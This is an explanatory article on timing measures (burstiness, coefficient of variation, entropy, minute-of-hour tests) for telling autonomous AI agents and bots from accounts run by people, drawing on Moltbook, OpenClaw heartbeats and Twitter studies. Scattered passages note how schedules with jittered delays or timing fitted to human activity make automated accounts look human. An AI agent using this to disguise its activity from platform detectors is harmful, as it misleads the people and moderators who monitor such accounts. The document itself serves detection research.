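# Activity timing as a way to tell autonomous AI agents from accounts run by people

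## What timestamps record and how they are measured

Activity timing analysis examines when an online account acts to work out who or what operates it. It uses timestamps, the dates and times that a platform attaches to posts, comments, edits or purchases. Researchers have used timestamps for nearly two decades to find automated accounts, mostly on social media. In 2026 they applied the same timing measures to AI agents, mainly on Moltbook, a social network for agents only that opened that January.

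Even with only a list of timestamps for one account, and no text, profile or network address, it is sometimes easy to infer who or what runs it. For example, *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) points out that no person is likely to post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. Most records are messier than that, and people who ask "is it a bot?" could mean any of three things.

### Three questions about one account

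An account is automated if software carries out its actions. That software is an AI agent if it is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it take actions such as posting or submitting code. The operator is the person or organisation that set up the account and can give it instructions. An action counts as autonomous if the agent took it without a person prompting that action.

An account can be automated without an AI agent running it, and an AI agent can write posts that are not autonomous. A shop's newsletter that software sends every Tuesday at 09:00 is automated, but no AI agent is involved, and a person wrote the text and chose the time. If someone prompts an AI agent each time they want to publish something, the agent writes and submits every post, but the timestamps follow that person's lunch breaks and evenings. If an operator tells an agent to take part in a forum and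 leaves it running unattended, the account is automated, an AI agent runs it, and its posts are autonomous. The newsletter and the unattended agent can leave identical timestamps, as can the agent prompted by hand and a person who types every word.

The technical route by which an action arrived is not enough to show whether a person or an AI agent took it. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 job offers on a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, and traced 99 of them to channels meant for software. They caution that a person could use such a channel themselves, or could be directing an agent that does. Conversely, a program that controls an ordinary web browser looks like a human visitor.

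Autonomy is also a matter of degree. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, compared 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and found that the agents tended to resemble their owners in topics, values and style, even when the owner had written no public description for the agent. An owner can therefore shape a post without having asked for it. Timing is evidence only about whether a person triggered the action.

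Some accounts are mixed, with a person taking some of the actions and software taking the rest. The early Twitter study *Who is Tweeting on Twitter* called them "cyborgs". *Russian trolls speaking Russian* (Vesselkov, Finley and Vankka, 2020) describes a likely case, accounts that Twitter linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. The researchers presume these accounts belonged to paid commentators, but their posts followed periodic patterns that suggest scheduling tools. Labelling such an account as either human or automated will be wrong for some of its actions.

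### Gaps between actions

Most timing measures start from the inter-event time, the gap between two consecutive recorded actions of one account. Six actions give five gaps. In the four quantities below, n is the number of gaps and τ is the length of a gap.

- Mean: μ = (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ) / n
- Standard deviation: σ = √{[(τ₁ − μ)² + … + (τₙ − μ)²] / n}
- Coefficient of variation: CoV = σ / μ
- Burstiness: B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ) = (CoV − 1) / (CoV + 1)

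The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically stray from their mean. Dividing it by the mean gives the coefficient of variation (CoV), which doesn't depend on how often an account acts. An account that acts every minute and one that acts every day have the same CoV if their gaps vary by the same proportion of the mean. Perfectly regular gaps give a CoV of 0. Burstiness converts the CoV to a scale from −1 (regular) through 0 (random) towards 1 (highly clustered). Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, credit the burstiness formula to Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*.

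"Random" here means that events follow a Poisson process, occurring at a constant average rate regardless of when the last one happened. The gaps between events follow an exponential distribution, in which the probability density of a gap of length τ is (1/μ)e^(−τ/μ). Short gaps are more common than long ones, and the standard deviation equals the mean, μ. Over a long record, the CoV is therefore 1 and B is 0.

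Random timing is not a good reason to think that a person runs an account. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains why a Poisson process is the natural starting assumption for an AI agent that reacts to a feed. Many independent accounts fill the feed, so new posts arrive more or less at random. If the agent decides about each post separately, its replies also come at random, even if nobody is prompting it.

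### Two accounts with the same average

Consider two accounts with six recorded actions each.

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in minutes | 240, 242, 238, 241, 239 | 2, 3, 5, 10, 1,180 |
| Mean | 240 | 240 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 470 |
| CoV | 0.006 | 1.96 |
| Burstiness B | −0.99 | 0.32 |

For Account A, the gaps differ from the mean by 0, 2, −2, 1 and −1 minutes. The squares of these differences add up to 10, their mean is 2, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 1.4 minutes. For Account B, the differences are −238, −237, −235, −230 and 940 minutes. Their squares add up to 1,104,538, the mean is about 220,908, and the standard deviation is 470 minutes. Both accounts act once every four hours on average, so the average alone is of little use for telling them apart.

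Account A is almost certainly automated. Whether a language model is involved, the gaps do not reveal, since a ten-line script could produce them.

Account B is harder to classify. Suppose it first acts at 21:40, acts four more times by 22:00, and next acts at 17:40 the following day. It could equally be a person who goes online after work or a script that clears a queue of waiting posts, then sits idle until the queue refills. Such batches are common among agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the 100 most active persistent accounts on Moltbook and found that 99 had irregular timing, with a CoV above 0.7, though many acted at a pace no person could keep up.

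Both results also depend on what the record contains. If a crawler misses the post that starts Account A's third gap, two gaps merge into one of 480 minutes and the CoV rises from 0.006 to 0.35. If observation of Account B stops after the first 20 minutes, its CoV falls from 1.96 to 0.62. The CoV also depends on which types of action are counted. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, computed it from posts alone, reasoning that comments are often reactions and blur the schedule, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues also pooled posts with comments. The same agent could appear regular in one study and irregular in the other.

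### Heartbeats

An AI agent acts only when something starts it, such as a message from its operator, a notification, or a heartbeat. A heartbeat is a scheduler that starts the agent at set intervals to run through a list of tasks. This is why people expected the activity of autonomous agents to have a recognisable rhythm.

OpenClaw, an open-source program for running an agent on one's own computer, is the usual example, and most agents on Moltbook used it. According to its documentation page *Heartbeat*, the program sends the language model a fixed prompt to read a checklist file and follow it. By default, it does this every 30 minutes, or every hour with certain logins to the AI company Anthropic. The model may then use its tools, for instance to read a forum and reply to a post. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a short acknowledgement, which the program discards by default,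 so outsiders don't see that the agent woke.

A 30-minute heartbeat need not produce 30-minute gaps. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and has a one-in-eight chance of posting each time will average 240 minutes between posts, as Accounts A and B do. If an agent acts on each waking with probability p, the CoV over a long record is √(1 − p), which is 0.94 here. By this measure, a perfectly punctual scheduler looks almost the same as random timing. Every gap is still close to a multiple of 30 minutes, which a plot of the gaps would show but the CoV does not. Li assumed wakings every four hours or more, a much slower cycle than OpenClaw's default.

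The program's settings also make the rhythm less regular. Tasks on the checklist can have their own intervals, say 30 minutes for an inbox and two hours for a calendar. The program postpones a heartbeat while certain other work is in progress. An operator can also trigger one by hand, so the resulting post comes from both the heartbeat machinery and a person's prompting. Lewis lists more causes of irregular timing that involve no human author: mentions by other accounts, automatic triggers from other services, retries after a platform has refused a request, a laptop shutting down, and an operator running out of paid usage. Lewis concludes, "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." That seems right for automation, but for the other two questions even regularity is not conclusive, as the newsletter shows.

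### Daily rhythm, order, entropy and delay

The diurnal rhythm is the daily pattern of active and quiet hours in an account's record. An analyst counts actions by hour of the day and looks for a silence long enough for sleep. If Account A continued its pattern for a week, it would show no such silence. But an agent's account can also be silent at night. OpenClaw has a setting for active hours, and its documentation gives the example of an agent limited to 09:00 to 22:00 New York time. An agent can also go quiet because its owner switches off the computer at bedtime or because a shared feed goes quiet overnight.

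Neither the CoV nor B depends on the order of the gaps. Shuffling Account B's five gaps would change neither number, even though five actions in a row followed by silence is a different pattern from actions on both sides of the silence. Goh and Barabási therefore add a memory coefficient, the correlation between each gap and the next. It is positive when short gaps tend to follow short gaps and long gaps tend to follow long ones, and negative when short and long gaps tend to alternate.

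Timing entropy measures how unpredictable the gaps between events are. The analyst sorts the gaps into bins by length, finds the share p of gaps in each bin, and computes H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. If every gap falls into one bin, H is 0. *Entropy-based Classification of 'Retweeting' Activity on Twitter* (2011) is based on the expectation that automated reposting with a regular pattern scores lower than human reposting. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) applies the same formula, with 20 bins, to events a visitor generates in a web browser.

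The weak point is the bins, as *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets* (2018) acknowledges. Accounts A and B show how much can hang on them:

- Round each gap to the nearest hour, and Account A scores 0 bits against 0.72 for Account B. This is the expected order.
- Cut at whole hours instead. Now 238 and 239 minutes fall into one bin and 240, 241 and 242 into the next, so Account A scores 0.97 and looks less predictable than Account B, still at 0.72.
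- Use one-minute bins, and no gap repeats in either account. Both score 2.32, the highest value possible for five gaps.

With thousands of gaps the trouble shrinks, though it does not vanish. An entropy score without its bins is hard to interpret.

The entropy rate takes order into account by measuring how unpredictable the next gap is to someone who knows all the earlier ones. Estimates from finite records can be too low, because long sequences of gaps tend to occur only once, and a sequence that has occurred once looks perfectly predictable. *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) describes the correction that Chu and colleagues used on Twitter in 2012. For each sequence length, they computed the conditional entropy and added a penalty equal to the share of sequences that occur only once multiplied by the entropy of single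 gaps. They took the lowest total across all lengths as their estimate.

Response latency is the time between something an account reacts to and its reaction. Measuring it requires timestamps for both events. It differs from the gap between an account's own actions. *RTbust* (2019), a method for finding automated reposting, uses both the delay between an original tweet and its repost and the gap between one repost and the next. A very short delay suggests automation because a person needs time to read and type. A long delay provides little evidence either way, since a program can be set to wait. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a median of 55 seconds between a Moltbook post and its first comment, but this figure does not describe a typical agent because the first comment comes from whichever account was fastest.

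### Cut-offs and errors

An analyst turns a measure into a test by choosing a cut-off. Li, for example, reads a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous operation and one above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Any cut-off will misclassify some accounts, and two rates describe how many. The true positive rate is the share of accounts flagged among those that have the property sought, and the false positive rate is the share flagged among those that don't. If a test flags 80 of 100 automated accounts and 10 of 200 accounts run by people, its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 5%.

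Both rates depend on which property the test is for, so a rate measured for one property does not apply to another. *RTbust* counts "bot" as the positive answer and "human" as the negative. Flagging the Tuesday newsletter is a correct detection in a test for automation, but a false positive in a test for AI agents or for autonomous AI agents. Calculating either rate also requires knowing by other means what the accounts really are, which is rare outside experiments.

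### Why short records mislead

With n gaps, the CoV cannot exceed √(n − 1). It reaches this limit when one gap takes up all the elapsed time and the others are zero. For example, gaps of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1,200 minutes have a mean of 240 and a standard deviation of 480, so their CoV is 2, the maximum for five gaps. This limit applies to the population formula for standard deviation, which divides by n. Some software divides by n − 1 instead, which raises the limit to √n and Account B's CoV to 2.19.

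Burstiness is also limited by the number of gaps, because it is calculated from the CoV. A CoV of 2 corresponds to a burstiness of 0.33, so Account B's 0.32 is close to the highest value that five gaps allow. With two gaps, burstiness can never be positive, and an account needs at least 362 gaps to reach 0.9. Kim and Jo saw this effect in about 698 million tweets from 5.5 million accounts, where burstiness was close to its upper limit among accounts with few tweets. Comparing the burstiness of a busy account with that of a quiet one is therefore unfair.

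The midpoint moves as well. Kim and Jo show that random timing gives a CoV of about √[(n − 1)/(n + 1)] in a short record, which for five gaps is 0.82 where a long record would give 1. They keep the general form of B and choose its coefficients so that regular, random and maximally clustered timing come out at −1, 0 and 1 for any n:

corrected B = [√(n + 1) × CoV − √(n − 1)] / [(√(n + 1) − 2) × CoV + √(n − 1)]

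For an ordinary record, n is again the number of gaps. Account A stays at −0.99, and Account B rises from 0.32 to 0.97. A later review, *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024), also describes an alternative measure of this kind as unaffected by record length.

The correction repairs the scale but does not account for chance variation, and Kim and Jo left the statistical error of their measure to future work. If an account acts purely at random, its CoV will fall below 0.5 about 13% of the time with five gaps and about 20% of the time with four. Li included accounts with as few as five posts, which means four gaps. At that length, roughly one random account in five would pass for a regular one, and none could enter Li's most irregular class, which requires a CoV above 2.

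Platform rules can distort the CoV even in a long record. Suppose a site allows one post per half-hour, and an account posts at random subject to that limit, averaging one post an hour. The limit removes every gap shorter than half an hour, so the CoV approaches 0.5 instead of 1 as the record grows. Luo and colleagues report that Moltbook nominally had this limit, and Li counts an agent as autonomous if its CoV is below 0.5. Kim and Jo offer a second correction that accounts for the shortest gap in the record.

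## How people's activity is spread over time

Any timing test compares an account's activity with a model of how people behave. The usual model assumes that people act in bursts separated by long pauses and stop once a day to sleep. Both assumptions are true of most people, but researchers disagree about what causes the bursts, and many people don't fit the model.

### Bursts from a to-do list

*The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (Barabási, 2005) used the e-mail records of several thousand people. For one sender chosen as an example, the probability density of a gap of length τ between consecutive e-mails fell roughly as 1/τ. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very long gaps are far more common than they would be with random timing. If an account acts at random once an hour on average, only about one gap in 22,000 lasts longer than ten hours. Under a 1/τ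 pattern, gaps of 100 to 1,000 minutes are as common as gaps of 1 to 10 minutes.

Barabási's explanation is that people work through their tasks in order of importance. The model runs as follows:

1. A person has a list of L tasks, each with a priority drawn at random between 0 and 1.
2. With probability p, the person does the task with the highest priority. Otherwise, they do one picked at random.
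3. The finished task leaves the list and a new one takes its place, with its own random priority. The person then returns to step 2.

A list of two tasks is enough to produce a heavy tail in waiting times. Suppose the person always does the more important task, and the one left over has a priority of 0.1. The person does it only if the next task to arrive has an even lower priority, which has a one-in-ten chance at each step. The leftover task therefore waits ten steps on average, and a task with a priority of 0.01 waits 100. Most new tasks get done at once, while a few wait a very long time. In Barabási's simulations with p close to 1, the distribution of waiting times fell as 1/τ, regardless of the list's length.

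Barabási also derived the exponent from a version of the model in which the chance of doing a task of priority x at each step is proportional to x^γ. Such a task waits about 1/x^γ steps, so if priorities are spread evenly, the density of waiting times τ is proportional to 1/τ^(1 + 1/γ). As γ grows, the person keeps more strictly to the most important task and the exponent approaches 1.

If the person instead does tasks in order of arrival or at random, long waits become exponentially rare, as they are under random timing. Barabási describes these two rules as common in services and computer-driven settings. The model's assumptions also fit a program that picks the most urgent item from a short list, so a heavy tail does not necessarily indicate a person.

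The exponent doesn't distinguish people from programs either. *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* gives an exponent of 3/2 for a task list of unlimited length, which a computer can keep more easily than a person can from memory. But *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* reports the same exponent for people's letter-writing.

A more basic difficulty is that the model describes how long tasks wait, whereas a timing test measures how long a person pauses between actions. The person in the model does something at every step and never pauses. Gaps between e-mails appear only if e-mail is one of several kinds of task, and Barabási assumed that these gaps follow the same pattern as the waits. In support, he found that the example sender's reply times also followed a 1/τ pattern, and that the size of a message did not predict how long the reply took.

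Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral reanalysed the same records in *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (2005) and preferred a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the gaps follow a bell curve. Even when they started from odds of nine to one in favour of Barabási's pattern, the data from 1,202 senders overwhelmingly favoured the log-normal, except when they tested Barabási's pattern on only a narrow range of gaps. They also objected that, with the settings meant to resemble people, 99.9% of tasks in the model are done the moment they arrive.

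Barabási, Goh and Vázquez answered their critics in *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"* (2005). An e-mail that arrives at 9:00 may get an immediate reply at 11:56, when its recipient first opens the inbox. They therefore measured reply times from the recipient's next outgoing e-mail, a sign that the person was at the computer, and found a large peak of immediate replies. They also argued that a power law and a log-normal are too similar to tell apart in records of this length, and asked what process would produce a log-normal. Their critics proposed no mechanism, and *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* called the theory of human timing "an open problem".

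### Bursts from sleep, work and short sessions

Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009), in *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, proposed a mechanism without priorities. People start sessions of e-mail at a rate that depends on the time of day and the day of the week:

ρ(t) = N_w × p_d(t) × p_w(t)

N_w is the average number of sessions a week, and p_d and p_w describe how session starts are spread over the day and the week. Once a session starts, the person sends some further e-mails at random, at a constant and much faster rate, then stops until the next session. Nights and weekends produce the long gaps between e-mails and sessions produce the short ones, and the mixture looks much like a 1/τ pattern.

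Malmgren and colleagues fitted the model to the same e-mail database, which covers 3,188 accounts at a European university over 83 days. They kept 394 accounts that had enough data and were probably not spammers or mailing lists. The records don't show which e-mails belong to the same session, so they used a program to estimate the grouping. It started from a random grouping, then repeatedly merged or split neighbouring sessions to bring the model's gaps closer to the real ones. It sometimes accepted a worse grouping to avoid getting stuck. At the 5% level, the researchers rejected their model for one of the 394 accounts and a 1/τ pattern with a cut-off for 344.

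This is good evidence that a queue isn't needed to explain the bursts. It is weaker evidence that the sessions are real, because the program chose them to match the same gaps that the test examined. Even a correct model should fail such a test for about 20 of 394 accounts by chance, so a single failure suggests a very flexible fit. Malmgren and colleagues also compared their model with a curve that had no daily cycle, rather than with a priority queue that had one. They accept that such a queue might do equally well, but prefer their own model because it is simpler.

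Anteneodo, Malmgren and Chialvo (2009), in *Poissonian bursts in e-mail correspondence*, report that the session model also reproduces correlations in e-mail timing, which a match to the gap lengths alone doesn't guarantee. Malmgren and colleagues suspect that most of these people could only reach their e-mail at the university, so some of the silence at night may be because they were away from a computer rather than asleep.

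### Removing the daily cycle

If sleep and work caused all the burstiness, removing the daily cycle from a record should leave random timing. Jo, Karsai and colleagues tested this in *Circadian pattern and burstiness in mobile phone communication* (2011), using 322 million calls by 5.2 million people over 119 days. They replaced ordinary time with a clock that runs fast in a person's busy hours and slowly in the quiet ones. On this clock, a night without calls might last only a few minutes. The adjustment spreads the person's calls evenly over the average day, so any remaining burstiness needs another explanation.

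Some burstiness remained after Jo and colleagues removed the daily and weekly cycles. B fell from 0.20 to 0.17 for a person with 200 calls, and from 0.47 to 0.25 for a person with 3,197 calls. They conclude that the cycles are not the whole cause, which seems right, although the cycles account for nearly half of the second person's burstiness. The result doesn't favour the queue model over the session model, because sessions would also produce burstiness that remains after the cycles are removed.

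People also react to their own recent actions and to each other. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents*, studied 6.6 million records of volunteering in Shenzhen, China. For about 80% of the volunteers with bursty timing, taking part once made them more likely to take part again soon. They also report that daily inactivity hardly affected burstiness, but their test was weaker than the phone study's because they restricted the records to 07:00–23:00, which already contained 98% of the activity.

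*Bursts and Triggers* (Qarkaxhija, Capraro and colleagues, 2025) examined contributions to 51 open-source software projects. Developers sometimes contributed unusually soon after someone else edited their code, and in 28 of the projects, chains of these fast responses were more common than chance would produce.

How widely people differ matters more for a timing test than what causes the bursts. The table converts each burstiness value into the equivalent CoV.

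| People measured | Burstiness B | Equivalent CoV |
|---|---|---|
| All developers in the 51 projects, average (Qarkaxhija and colleagues) | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| Callers with 200 calls, average (Jo and colleagues) | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Most active 10% of developers, average (Qarkaxhija and colleagues) | 0.46 | 2.7 |
| Volunteers with bursty timing, median (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.65 | 4.7 |
| One very active Wikipedia editor (*Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena*) | 0.91 | 22 |

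These values can't be ranked fairly because the records differ in length. Short records probably explain part of the low figure for all developers, many of whom contributed only a few times.

Some people's activity isn't bursty. Zhang and colleagues counted a volunteer as bursty if B was at least 0.3 and the gaps between activities had a heavy tail. About a third of the volunteers with at least 50 recorded activities (8,049 of 24,234) did not qualify. Jo and colleagues found a few callers with negative burstiness, whose timing would not count as a sign of human prompting under Li's cut-offs for Moltbook.

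A person's burstiness can also change with circumstances. Among 1,204 volunteers with enough data from both periods, B was typically 0.35 higher during China's pandemic restrictions than afterwards. The later period was much shorter, which may account for some of the difference.

Software can produce the same bursts if it is prompted at times that follow human patterns. Zhang and colleagues simulated volunteers with a language model. When they asked the model every waking hour whether to take part, the median burstiness (B) was −0.14. When they timed the questions using a process fitted to the real volunteers' activity, the median rose to about 0.37.

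### One person's day

Daily rhythms are more specific to each person than burstiness is, and they are fairly stable. Aledavood, López and colleagues (2015), in *Daily rhythms in mobile telephone communication*, followed 24 people for 18 months as they left school and started work or university. They split the 74,124 calls into three six-month periods and calculated the share of each person's calls that fell in each hour of the day. They compared these profiles using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ.

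A person's profile differed from their own profile in the next period by 0.05 on average, and from other people's by 0.083. This held even though the participants were calling largely different people by the end. All 24 made few calls at night, but some were most active in the morning and others often called at late hours. The profile distinguishes people only roughly, since on average about 13% of the comparisons with other people showed a smaller difference than the person's own change over time.

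Aledavood, Lehmann and Saramäki (2015), in *On the Digital Daily Cycles of Individuals*, found the same persistence in four sets of calls, texts and e-mails, each covering eight weeks. In one small European town, however, texting peaked later in the day than calling, perhaps because a late text disturbs people less. Gapate, Kamyar and Smarr (2025), in *Evidence for strong modality-dependence of chronotype assessment*, used data from a calendar app and similarly concluded that whether someone appears to be a morning or evening person may depend on the activity recorded. An account's quiet hours are therefore only a rough guide to when its owner sleeps.

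Even people with stable habits vary from day to day. Luong and Aledavood (2026), in *Quantifying the Persistence of Daily Routines*, measured sleep, movement and device use for 1,086 people across 153,000 days in total. About eight types of day described most of the variation. Each person's two most common types covered 58% of their days on average, so a profile built on those two types would get the other 42% wrong.

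The timing of activity also differs between whole communities. Yasseri, Sumi and Kertész compared 34 language editions of Wikipedia in *Circadian patterns of Wikipedia editorial activity* (2011). In most of them, editing was lowest at around 6 a.m., climbed quickly until noon, then rose slowly to a peak at about 9 p.m. Villamil Carrillo and Gandica found exceptions in edits from 2001 to 2010, reported in *Temporal patterns of preferences through Wikipedia editing in different languages* (2026). The Vietnamese edition had three daily peaks, at about 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m. The Japanese edition had a single peak between 9 and 10 p.m. on both weekdays and weekends.

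These curves combine the activity of thousands of editors, and Aledavood, Lehmann and Saramäki warn against inferring an individual's habits from such totals. An account whose activity differs from its community's curve is not suspicious for that reason alone.

### People who look like machines

Separate figures for night workers, insomniacs and travellers are hard to find, but we can work out what their records would look like.

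- **Night workers** have a quiet period in the wrong place. Someone in London who sleeps from 08:00 to 16:00 in winter leaves the same record as someone in Alaska who sleeps from 23:00 to 07:00. *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years* (2026) describes a model that estimates a Reddit user's bedtime from timestamps, but it needs to know the user's time zone.
- **Insomniacs** may be active at different hours on different nights. Each day can still contain a long silence, but a total for each hour over several weeks may show no quiet hours.
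- **Travellers** can have the same problem while sleeping normally. Suppose someone sleeps from 23:00 to 07:00 in London for two weeks in winter, then keeps the same local hours in Tokyo for two weeks. In London time, the Tokyo nights run from 14:00 to 22:00. The two sleeping periods don't overlap, so the month's total can show activity in every hour of the day.

An account shared by people in different time zones can also be active at all hours. Wikipedia's language editions are a useful comparison. Yasseri and colleagues measured each edition's "sleep depth", the difference between its highest and lowest hourly activity. It was 5.6 for Italian, whose speakers mostly live in one time zone, and 2.3 for Simple English, which has editors around the world. They reproduced the flatter curves by adding together several copies of a normal daily curve, each shifted to a different time zone. Activity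 on a company account with staff in London, New York and Tokyo would add up in the same way, leaving no quiet period at night even if people wrote every post by hand.

An account with scheduled posts can be active while its owner is asleep or offline. Manzoor, Kwak and Kalnis (2015), in *Scheduling Broadcasts in a Network of Timelines*, describe scheduling tools from Twitter, Buffer and HootSuite. People commonly scheduled posts for the hours when their followers were most active, so the timestamps show when the audience was awake rather than when the owner was. Someone in Paris with mostly American followers could appear to be active all night.

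Very heavy users are harder to judge. Yasseri and colleagues found that activity by unregistered Wikipedia editors, who mostly make a few edits each, fell further at night than overall activity did in most editions. They suggest that only very committed editors work through the night. But they counted every edit, so automated accounts may have contributed to the night-time activity.

Manzoor and colleagues plotted the posting times of 12 of the most active accounts on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, for two fortnights in 2012. Most had a daily quiet period, but a few posted at all hours. The plots alone can't show whether those few were individuals, teams or software.

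### What "never sleeps" can show

Concluding that an account isn't run by a person because it "never sleeps" is unreliable if that means only that its monthly total has no quiet hours. The traveller in the example above slept eight hours every night but would still be classed as not a person. A better test is to check the longest silence on each day, with events in their original order.

If an account goes a whole week without a gap of more than three hours between actions, almost certainly either software performed some of the actions or more than one person used the account. This check only works for busy accounts, since an account that posts twice a day has long gaps whether a person or software runs it.

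Even a clear lack of any daily break for sleep doesn't show that an account is automated, let alone run by an AI agent, because a team working in shifts would produce the same pattern. Before concluding that the account is automated, an investigator should find out whether several people share it and whether they schedule posts in advance.

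## Field studies of automated accounts on social media

Most attempts to recognise automated accounts by their timestamps used data from Twitter, which was unusually easy to get. As *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets* explains, anyone could download up to 1% of all tweets as they appeared, plus the latest 3,200 tweets from a given account. Twitter ended free access in 2023, so these studies are now mainly of historical interest. They tested only whether an account was automated, not whether an AI agent ran it.

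### The minute-and-second test

Zhang and Paxson proposed the simplest test in 2011. It uses the minute of the hour and the second of the minute at which an account posts, not the gaps between posts. *Broker Bots* (2014) gives their reasoning that automated posts come from "job schedulers that execute tasks at specific times or intervals". A program that runs hourly might post at 09:05, 10:05 and 11:05, while a person has little reason to prefer a particular minute and even less to prefer a particular second.

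The test sorts an account's posts into bins and measures how unevenly they fall:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − E)² / E

Oᵢ is the number of posts in bin i, and E is the number each bin would hold if the posts were spread evenly. *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets* uses 15 bins, so each covers four minutes of the hour. For an account with 60 posts, E is 4. If seven bins hold three posts, seven hold five and one holds four, χ² is 3.5. If all 60 posts fall in one bin, χ² is 840. For posts at random times, χ² averages 14 and exceeds 23.7 only about 5% of the time. The test doesn't work on the hours of the day, because people don't post evenly over 24 hours when they have to sleep and work.

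The χ² test can reveal a schedule that the CoV misses. For example, the agent from the first section wakes every 30 minutes and posts on one waking in eight. If it wakes at 7 and 37 minutes past the hour, its 60 posts fall into two bins, and χ² is about 390.

A schedule that doesn't fit neatly into an hour can pass the χ² test. If an account posts every 77 minutes, each post falls 17 minutes later in the hour than the last, so 60 posts land on every minute once and χ² is 0. That is suspicious because random posts are almost never so even. *Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework* (Shevtsov, Tzagkarakis and colleagues, 2021) treats both very low and very high values as signs of automation. The seconds at which the account posts would probably also reveal the automation, unless its posts went out with varying delays.

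People can also fail the test, because the formula assumes that posts are independent. Five posts written within two minutes will usually fall in the same bin. If a person writes 60 posts in 12 such bursts at random times, and each burst stays within one bin, χ² averages about 70, far above the 23.7 cut-off. The seconds within a burst are still scattered, so the same person should pass the seconds half of the test. Failing on seconds is therefore much better evidence of automation than failing on minutes.

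Zhang and Paxson's method classed 16% of active Twitter accounts as highly automated. It also flagged 11% of the accounts that appeared to post only through a web browser, which suggests that some software was disguising how it posted. Both percentages count accounts that failed a test, which were not confirmed to be bots. *Broker Bots* compared busy accounts and found similar timing plots for bots and non-bots.

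The minute at which accounts post can help identify automation even when their hours of activity look normal. *Five Incidents, One Theme* (2013) describes political spam campaigns whose tweets spiked at five minutes past the hour in Russia and 15 minutes past in Mexico. The spam peaked at the same hours of the day as legitimate traffic.

### Entropy and the mixed accounts

For *Who is Tweeting on Twitter*, Chu and colleagues collected 512,407 accounts in late 2009 and sorted them into humans, bots and mixed accounts. They first labelled 6,000 accounts by hand, half to train their classifier and half to test it. They usually read at least 60 tweets per account, followed the links, and looked at the profile and the software used for posting. They took original and specific remarks as signs of a person, and duplicate tweets, spam links and automatic news feeds as signs of a bot. Accounts that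 showed both were labelled mixed. They discarded accounts they found too hard to label, which made the test easier than real use would be.

The classifier combined timing entropy with the text, the share of tweets containing links, and the posting software. It scored each class with a weighted sum of these features and chose the class with the highest score. The weight on entropy was 14.3 for humans, 9.7 for mixed accounts and 4.4 for bots, so irregular timing pushed an account towards "human". The researchers calculated entropy only for accounts with more than 100 tweets, because accounts that go inactive for months and then post heavily made shorter records too noisy.

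The test set gave these results:

| Label given by hand | Classed as human | Classed as mixed | Classed as bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (1,000) | 949 | 51 | 0 |
| Mixed (1,000) | 98 | 828 | 74 |
| Bot (1,000) | 0 | 63 | 937 |

The classifier never confused a human with a bot. All 286 errors involved the mixed class, partly because its boundaries depend on policy. Many mixed accounts belonged to companies whose software posted news while employees occasionally answered customers. The researchers point out that such an account could count as a bot under a strict rule and as human under a loose one.

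Mixing automated and human posts on one account also hides regular timing. If software posts every hour on the hour and a person adds a post at 10:20, a 60-minute gap becomes gaps of 20 and 40 minutes. A few such posts a day are enough to make the gaps look irregular. The minute-and-second test works better because the software's posts still fall on the hour.

It is hard to say how much of this success was due to timing. The people who labelled the accounts looked at links, spam and posting software, and the classifier used the same clues, so it separated humans from bots cleanly partly because it applied rules similar to theirs.

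The researchers then ran the classifier on the whole collection and estimated that 48.7% of accounts were human, 37.5% mixed and 13.8% bots. If it made errors at the same rates as in the test, the true shares would be closer to 47%, 42% and 11%. In that case, about one account in nine was automated, or more than half if mixed accounts are counted.

### Models of human gaps

The Rest-Sleep-and-Comment model, which Ferraz Costa and colleagues proposed in 2015, turned the burstiness of human activity into a way to find bots. They found four patterns in the gaps between posts on Twitter and Reddit:

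- The gaps have a heavy tail, like those between e-mails.
- Gaps cluster around two typical lengths, one short and one long.
- There are periodic spikes, which a daily routine would produce.
- Each gap tends to resemble the one before it.

Ferraz Costa and colleagues modeled a person as alternating between posting and resting, with breaks for sleep. They flagged an account as a suspected bot if the gaps between its posts differed from those the model produces. They reported a precision above 94%, meaning that more than 94% of the flagged accounts were bots.

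Precision depends heavily on how common bots are in the sample. A test with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% has a precision of 94% if half the accounts are bots. If one in 20 is a bot, its precision is 46%, so most of the accounts it flags belong to people.

Radziwill and Benton (2016) compared accounts using time maps, which plot each post by the time since the previous post and the time until the next. With times in minutes, Account A from the first section, which posts about every four hours, would appear as a tight cluster around (240, 240). Account B would appear as three points near the origin and one far away at (10, 1,180). Unlike the CoV, the plot keeps some information about the order of the gaps. Radziwill and Benton found differences between bots, people who posted by hand and people who used scheduling services, but noted that time maps could also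 help developers build bots that look more human.

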